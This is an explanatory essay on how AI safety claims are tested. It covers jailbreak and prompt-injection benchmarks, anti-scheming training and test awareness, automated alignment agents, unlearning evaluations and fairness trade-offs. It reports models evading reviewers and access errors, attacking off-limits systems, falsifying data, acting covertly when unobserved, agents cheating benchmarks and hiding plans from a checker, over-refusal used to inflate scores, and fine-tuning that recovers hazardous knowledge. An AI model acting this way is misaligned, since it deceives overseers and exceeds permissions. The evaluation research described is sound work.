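| Harmful requests | Difficult examples based on real use | Share of safe answers |
| Harmful requests to agents | Difficult examples based on real use, in which the model can take actions | Share of cases with safe actions |
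| Fixed jailbreaks | Attacking models, with half the prompts from one that OpenAI did not use for training data | Share of attacks the model refuses |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Attackers that adapt to the answers, none of them used in training | Share of cases in which the model resists all n attempts |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's test | GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind used in training | Share of attacks the model resists |
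| Prompt injection, Gray Swan's test | 1,810 selected attacks | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts |

The last two rows concern the same property. It looks nearly solved on OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, where the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but Gray Swan's 8.5% suggests otherwise. The tests differ in their attacks, scenarios and attempt budgets, so no single factor explains the gap. But OpenAI also trained the model with the GPT-Red approach, so its own test is more likely than Gray Swan's to overstate the improvement.

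The two jailbreak tests are better evidence of general robustness because they use held-out attackers. OpenAI describes the attackers in the multi-turn test as quite different from those used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. In the fixed jailbreak test, half of the prompts come from an attacker used in training and half from a held-out one, so a reader needs separate results for each half. A combined score of 90% could mean 100% on the first half and 80% on the second.

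A new model can also look more robust than older ones simply because nobody has yet searched for the prompts that defeat it. OpenAI had its attacking models write the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose the prompts for these tests in the same way, that choice explains part of the gap.

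A model that refused everything would pass every harmlessness test in the table. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improved on both measures. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the extra filters that protect the public product, so the results apply to the model alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly reports tests of the model's safeguards, including new and harder ones, and of user wellbeing, honesty, safety when acting as an agent, and alignment. Both companies have had to make their tests harder as models improve, and OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. OpenAI warns that readers generally can't compare its latest scores with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, judges and data change. Comparing scores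 from two companies is even harder, since each writes its own tests.

### Tests for deception

"Does not deceive" is harder to test, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Evaluators therefore build situations where they know what information the model has and where deception would be useful to it. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, the model gets a task that requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Another test looks for false reports about coding work, such as falsely claiming to have checked something. Sol's rate on that test was four times Astra's.

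*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training can stop scheming in general. A model schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, conducted the study. Since they could not observe scheming directly, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

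Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini a written specification with rules against covert actions and strategic deception, and a requirement to tell people when the models' principles conflicted. They then trained the models to reason about these rules before acting. To check whether the training had a general effect, they ran 26 tests that differed substantially from the training situations and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

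This is much better evidence than a low rate on the training tasks would have been. The training also reduced covert actions in models that the researchers had first given misaligned goals. But it did not eliminate covert actions, and further attempts to provoke misbehaviour succeeded. The 26 tests may also have shared a flaw, because the models' reasoning often included statements that they were being tested.

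### When models recognise the test

Suppose a model acts covertly in a share c_a of cases when it recognises a test and c_u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

$$a\,c_a+(1-a)\,c_u$$

Suppose c_a is 2% and c_u is 20%. A model that recognises 40% of its tests has a measured rate of 12.8%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model would act covertly in 20% of cases both before and after training.

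Even 26 tests would not expose this problem if the model recognised them all as tests. This is an extreme case of correlated errors between tests. Schoen and colleagues also varied the models' awareness of being tested, and found that increasing it led to fewer covert actions and reducing it led to more. They conclude that awareness may explain at least part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%, but their experiments don't show that it explains all of it.

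The same doubt applies to newer models. OpenAI and Apollo Research both tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where a model might break rules or mislead people. The table shows how often each model did something the evaluators regarded as misbehaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automatic reviewer's decision | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
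| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing harm by accident or without permission in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra does better than Sol in all seven rows, and OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra. The improvement ranges from twofold to about two-hundredfold. Most of the tests use situations chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The replayed coding tasks are closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models continue from there with simulated tools. This test shows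 the smallest relative improvement, although it is based on only 34 flagged cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Astra also recognises tests more often. Its written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that openly expressed awareness does not explain the difference, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the content of its written reasoning, which makes this check less reliable for Astra.

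Awareness was more common in Apollo's tests. Astra mentioned it in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that, because awareness was so common, the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to the exercise, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access but only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when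 it correctly recognises a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI had not yet determined whether this was so.

### Automated researchers and held-out tests

The pressure to adapt training methods to tests will grow if AI systems take over safety training, since they can try hundreds of methods in a few days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, examined how well methods found this way perform on other tests. They gave teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of ten failures each to fix in a small open model. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and vulnerability to prompt injection. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

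The agents had between three and five benchmarks to improve for each failure. For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 the new method closed:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies k fractions together and takes the kth root. A method that closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, while a method that closes 50% on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. This makes it pointless for an agent to neglect any benchmark.

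For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark secret from the agents and stored it where the agents' accounts could not read it. The secret benchmark had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents worked on ordinary prompts, and the secret benchmark used a model that operates software tools. The rule excluded tests of lying on instruction, which Chen and colleagues treat as a different mechanism from lying under pressure, so a gain on their deception tests may not extend to it. Some of the secret benchmarks were very similar to the known ones. For power seeking, both used text-based games from the same collection, with different games in each.

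The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. They tested those methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

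These results depended on having several benchmarks. When one team had a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve on, its best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

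Part of the reason is that refusing more often is an easy way to raise a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. One rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Exposing such a model takes a test of a different requirement, willingness to help with harmless requests. A second jailbreak benchmark would not necessarily expose it, since the model would refuse there too.

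The main experiment checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but these tests were not very sensitive. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because, with 200 test prompts, Chen and colleagues could not reliably distinguish drops of that size from chance.

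More optimisation did not always improve safety. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different points in the agents' ranking. Almost all of the improvement under Petri came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. In a separate run on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, they accepted only unusually original methods. The winning method beat the ordinary one on the agents' own benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

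Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, trying to raise their scores without improving the model. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that checked their code. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

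In a final experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the agent was optimising the Petri score. Chen and colleagues did reject any method that made the model more aware of tests, which rules out one way of raising the score without improving behaviour in real use. Only a test that the agent had not optimised for would show how much of the remaining gain is real.

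## How is the claim that a model has unlearned something tested?

Evaluators question the model about the subject, try to draw the knowledge out with unusual prompts, and retrain or otherwise alter the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. Models often pass the direct questioning but show the knowledge again after being altered. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, such as the contents of a copyrighted novel, a person's private details or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. It aims to do more than refusal training, since a model that refuses a request may still know the answer.

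The surest way to remove knowledge from a model is to train a new one without the documents that contain it. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this exact unlearning and the gold standard for judging other methods. It is rarely practical for large language models, because each unlearning request would need another expensive training run and developers struggle to identify the relevant documents. Developers instead fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further, and usually have no retrained model to compare it with.

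### Three claims behind one word

A developer who says a model has unlearned something may mean any of three things. The weights in the last row are the model's learned parameters.

| Claim | Kind of test | How a model could pass and still have the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not state the knowledge | Ordinary questions | It has learned to avoid certain words |
| Nobody can bring it to state the knowledge | Jailbreaks, other languages, hints | The evaluator missed the prompts that work |
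| Nobody can cheaply recover the knowledge from its weights | Fine-tuning, or reading and altering internal activity | It resists the particular kind of alteration tested |

Passing the first test is weak evidence for the third claim. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the last part of a network, which turns internal activity into words, can become insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still carry. Yet according to *PrivUn* (2026), three common unlearning benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) cover only attackers who observe the model's outputs, not those who manipulate the model.

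### Eight tests of a model that had forgotten Harry Potter

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied many tests to one unlearned model, "Who's Harry Potter", in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Eldan and Russinovich had made the model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced details specific to the Harry Potter books. To test it, they gave it the openings of Harry Potter passages and had GPT-4 grade the continuations. A continuation scored 1 if it contained something unique to the books that the prompt hadn't mentioned, 0.2 if it only had typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The average score, which they called Familiarity, was 77% lower than for the original model.

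Lynch and colleagues set no pass marks, so the verdicts below are approximate.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Passed: Familiarity stayed below the original model's, although both models did badly |
| 2. Jailbreak prompts | Partly failed: Familiarity rose modestly |
| 3. A summary or the opening lines of the first book in the prompt | Partly failed: Familiarity rose |
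| 4. Fine-tuning on sentences from the books | Failed: with 8,000 sentences, Familiarity came close to the original model's usual level |
| 5. Trivia questions | Failed: it beat the original model on short answers, and was not far behind when choosing between two answers |
| 6. Reading answers from internal activity | Failed: on easy questions, this worked as well as on the original model |
| 7. Comparison with telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter | Passed: unlearning lowered Familiarity further |
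| 8. Familiarity with related subjects | Failed: it fell in four of five subjects, including English mythology |

The trivia result is the most damaging because it contradicts even the weakest of the three claims. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity suited this unlearning method unusually well. A model needs Harry Potter vocabulary to score highly on Familiarity, and the training had taught it to avoid that vocabulary. The trivia test only requires the model to choose between two answers by writing "A" or "B". The 77% fall in Familiarity was therefore largely the result of narrow adaptation to one way of testing.

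Only the first six tests are formulations of the same requirement. The seventh compares unlearning with an alternative that takes fewer resources, and the eighth checks a different requirement, that the model keep its other knowledge. Unlearning can also have side effects on harmless questions that share words with the forgotten material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which such words triggered worse answers from the model.

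Testing this broadly was unusual. Lynch and colleagues list 17 earlier works on unlearning in language models. None of them tested with other languages or jailbreaks, and only one tested with fine-tuning.

However, their own fine-tuning test is hard to interpret. The 8,000 sentences made up about a tenth of the Harry Potter books, so the training may have retaught the model about Harry Potter instead of uncovering what it still knew. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes the same objection to popular tests that use prompts or change the weights, arguing that these often add information to the model. It recommends that evaluators add as little information as possible and also test open-ended writing.

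### Telling hidden facts from missing ones

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that largely avoids this problem. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget the years of many historical events. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on the correct years for some of the events and asks about the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one. If the model can now date the other events, those dates must still have been in its weights, and the fine-tuning only reversed a general tendency not to give them.

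Deeb and Roger call the facts used for retraining T and the facts used for the final test V. The developer applies unlearning to both sets, but the evaluator retrains only on T. They define full removal with an example, the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally,

$$I\big(U(\theta),Y\big)=0$$

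where θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as evidence. High accuracy after retraining means that the weights still contained the answers.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text and well on other text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge exam, and a set of questions about hazardous subjects from which they had removed overlapping questions. They used prose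 statements of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing. In the main comparison, they allowed unlearning to lower accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

Their measure of success for the retraining is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sources. This figure overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

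The results were different for a fourth set, random names and birth years that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which could mean that almost nothing remained. Facts learned recently may be easier to remove than facts from a model's main training, although Deeb and Roger tried only one set of this kind. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* notes that invented facts let researchers simulate retraining, since the original model never saw them. Benchmarks that use such facts provide a good comparison but may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

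Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself in two ways. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after retraining on T, so T taught it little about V. They then built a model with hidden knowledge by training only the first half of its layers to learn the birthdays, then only the second half to suppress some of them, so the facts remained in the first half. Retraining raised its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%.

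Failure to recover V doesn't prove removal. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide them into independent facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model may also infer an unlearned fact from related facts it retains. For example, a model that has unlearned who someone's grandmother is could infer it from the names of their mother and their mother's mother. Deeb and Roger's test isn't designed to detect such inferences because it relies on unrelated facts.

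### Can one kind of test stand in for another?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the second and third claims directly. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress biology knowledge that could be misused. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65, then ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six tampering attacks, which change the weights or internal activity. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

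| Model | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompt attacks, but tampering restored most of the lost accuracy. The only method that resisted tampering well damaged the model so badly that it often failed to produce fluent text. According to the abstract, unlearning can be undone within 16 training steps, although the listed settings include runs of up to 50. Even 50 steps is very little compared with the original training.

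Success rates for the five prompt attacks were closely correlated across the 65 models (0.78 to 0.97), so a sixth similar prompt attack would add little information. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with the prompt attacks. Adding the tampering attacks to a statistical model that predicted the worst result under prompt attacks raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

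Fine-tuning also gave a useful pessimistic estimate of how much prompt attacks could recover. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack for 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much for 60 models. This estimate can therefore be too low. The evidence is also weaker than a count of 65 suggests, because all the models came from one original and most were successive versions from the same training runs. The institute also had its own set of biology questions. Models' ordinary scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.64, but the amount tampering restored on the first set was generally a weak guide to results on the second.

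Even two fine-tuning tests can rank unlearning methods differently. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods that push a model's outputs away from its old answers are generally better at resisting retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods that disturb its internal activity are better at resisting fine-tuning on other subjects. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could favour the wrong method.

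### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the training data gives a useful comparison, because a filtered model should lack the knowledge from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the data and others on data without the documents a filter had flagged for hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

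They fine-tuned the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas other researchers had consistently undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting) but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Unrelated text could hardly have taught a model biology, so circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

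The question format also affected the comparison. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the original biology test. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They added a second format in which the model scored each answer without seeing the alternatives. Circuit breaking did slightly better in the multiple-choice format, and filtering did slightly better in the second.

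Filtering did not stop models from doing well on 1,000 questions that each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking did stop them, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model can therefore lack knowledge in its weights and still state it when given a source. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the source, since a person who can find the source could also read it.

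O'Brien and colleagues studied fairly small models that had not been trained to act as chatbots. Stronger attacks might recover more knowledge. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as writing toxic text.

Two works from 2026 question what slow relearning means. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rewriting some of the unfiltered model's parameters in a mathematically equivalent form left its outputs unchanged but made it recover more slowly than the filtered model in the same test. The result applies only to those runs and that amount of training, but it shows that a model can relearn slowly for reasons other than missing information.

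Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, deliberately made relearning harder. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, during the main training, repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such text badly. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as a model that had only been filtered. Filtering had already excluded most of the medical information, so missing information probably explains little of the extra resistance. The method may suit a developer who wants to make misuse harder, but the extra resistance is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

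### Checking the measures themselves

Researchers can also check a measure of unlearning on models whose knowledge they control. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) does this for 12 measures. A faithful measure should give consistently higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that lack it. A robust measure's score should not rise after a harmless change, such as storing the weights less precisely. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 measures using 30 models trained with the material and 30 trained without it. Its own measure, which examines internal activity, ranked first, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

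A few designs allow a direct comparison with retraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores Harry Potter knowledge in a component the developer can switch off. With the component off, the model matched one retrained without the books in predicting their text and in a second test of knowledge about them. But this design requires the developer to plan for removal before training.

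### How strict does the test need to be?

A company could object that recovery from the weights is the wrong test for a model that people use only through its website. Users can write prompts but can't alter the weights, so the second claim may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard to access. The strongest prompt attack on the model with representation rerouting reached only 28%, close to guessing, so it might be unnecessary to reject that model because tampering reached 66%.

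Nobody can try every prompt. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes reporting the highest accuracy under a varied set of jailbreaks, but a new jailbreak could still raise that figure. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests for closed models too, much as engineers test a building under more weight than they expect it to carry. Tampering may also become possible if someone steals the weights or the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

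The objection doesn't apply once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer can't recall the copies. A business that adapts the model might even restore the knowledge by accident, as fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did with circuit breaking.

An open release may still not need full removal if recovery is difficult enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of computing, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect suitable training text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A claim of resistance should therefore specify how much computing and text the attacker had, just as a threat model for images specifies the permitted change.

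Results also vary with who runs the test. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to research that *TamperBench* (2026) cites, other testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred. *TamperBench* applies a common set of nine tampering attacks to 21 models with published weights, so that readers can compare defences under the same conditions.

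## What if formulations of the same requirement conflict?

If two formulations conflict, a system can do well on one only by doing worse on the other, so a poor score on the second doesn't prove that the developer adapted the system to the first test. Fairness is the clearest case, because researchers have proved that a system can rarely satisfy some common definitions of it at the same time.

The proofs followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that helps American courts estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the data and found that both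 sides' figures were correct, but that they had used different definitions of fairness.

| Definition | What has to be equal for both groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, or statistical parity | The share of people labelled high risk |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk) and the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders labelled low risk) |
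| Equal predictive value, or predictive parity | The share of people labelled high risk who reoffend |
| Calibration | The share who reoffend among people with the same score, for every score |

The last two are similar, but a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive value. If the high-risk label covers scores from 5 to 10, and one group's scores in that range are mostly 9s while the other's are mostly 5s, the label will be right more often for the first group.

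### Why error rates and predictive value conflict

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. This share is the base rate. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) people as high risk. If PPV is the predictive value, then for every PPV correct labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of non-reoffenders labelled high risk is

$$pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

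Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula for the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both. In group A, it flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and 233 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 47%. In group B, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 20%.

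A developer can choose which rates differ between the groups but can't make them all equal. In the table below, tool 1 is the one just described, and each of the other two tools equalises a different pair of rates. The first figure in each cell is for group A and the second is for group B.

| Tool | Predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate | Labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
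| 1 | 60%, 60% | 30%, 30% | 47%, 20% | 58%, 35% |
| 2 | 60%, 60% | 70%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 25%, 35% |
| 3 | 78%, 60% | 30%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 45%, 35% |

None of the three achieves demographic parity either.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal predictive value and equal false negative rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a considerable imbalance at a higher cut-off.

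### The general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group. Of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, 70% reoffend.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
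- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. In a calibrated system, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate, so

$$p=py+(1-p)x,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad (1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y)$$

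If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation fixes the ratio of p to 1 − p, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a tool could then satisfy all three without being useful, by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They don't recommend which condition to give up, and their result covers human judges as well as algorithms.

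A developer can still improve a tool under two definitions at once without contradicting the theorem. Suppose better information raises tool 1's predictive value from 60% to 90% in both groups, with the same false negative rate. The false positive rates fall from 47% and 20% to about 8% and 3%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 27 points to about 4, while predictive value stays equal. So a developer can't justify every large gap by citing the theorem.

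Both proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, which is a stand-in for committing a crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from how reoffending is measured.

### Telling a conflict from narrow adaptation

A worse score on a second formulation has at least three possible explanations. The developer may have adapted the system narrowly to the first formulation, the two formulations may conflict mathematically, or the second may express a value that the developer has reason not to pursue in this setting. An evaluator can tell these apart by asking whether any system could do better on both.

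Sometimes a formula shows that the conflict is unavoidable. With the base rates above, no tool can have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups and also have equal false positive rates. More often, the evaluator has to look for a system that does better on both formulations without losing accuracy, such as an earlier version, a competitor's system or a new one trained on both. If there is one, the poor result was avoidable. If the search fails, the conflict may be real, or nobody may have found the right method yet. The proof by Tramèr and Boneh that some kinds of robustness exclude each other applies to artificial data, so it can't settle the question for real photographs.

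When formulations really conflict, someone has to choose between them, and the choice depends on the label's consequences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty, say three years, and everyone else the minimum, say one year. Under tool 1, non-reoffenders in group A serve about six months longer on average than non-reoffenders in group B. Tool 2 removes that difference, but reoffenders in group A then serve almost ten months less on average than those in group B. If a high-risk label led to help instead of punishment, missing people who need help might be the greater harm.

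Whether a system should satisfy demographic parity is partly a question of values. Employers may want, or be legally required, to hire from different groups in equal proportion, but Chouldechova finds the criterion hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A court may never have wanted the same share of each group to be labelled high-risk, so a tool that fails demographic parity has not necessarily adapted to another test. This is an example of Jacobs and Wallach's point that disputes about measuring fairness are often disputes about what fairness means.

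Developers get little guidance on such choices. Of the 74 papers Roth and colleagues surveyed, four recommended leaving the use of specification metrics to an expert, and three recommended using them to find faults in a system.

A gap can also close because the developer has made the system worse. Tool 3 becomes tool 1 if it wrongly labels another 133 people in group A as high risk. Predictive value is then equal, but only because the label has become less reliable for group A, and nobody in group B has gained anything. A report that gave only the difference in predictive value would show this as progress. Evaluators should therefore publish the rates for each group as well as the gaps.

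### Removing bias from one measure

No comparable theorem forces measures of bias in language models to conflict, so a disagreement between them is more often a reason to suspect narrow adaptation. Early research focused on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its position along a "gender direction", the line from "she" to "he". If "nurse" lay nearer the "she" end, they counted it as biased towards women.

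Bolukbasi and colleagues removed this component from the finished embeddings for words that have no inherent gender. Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single number, which users could then delete. Both methods greatly reduced bias along the gender direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether the gender associations remained.

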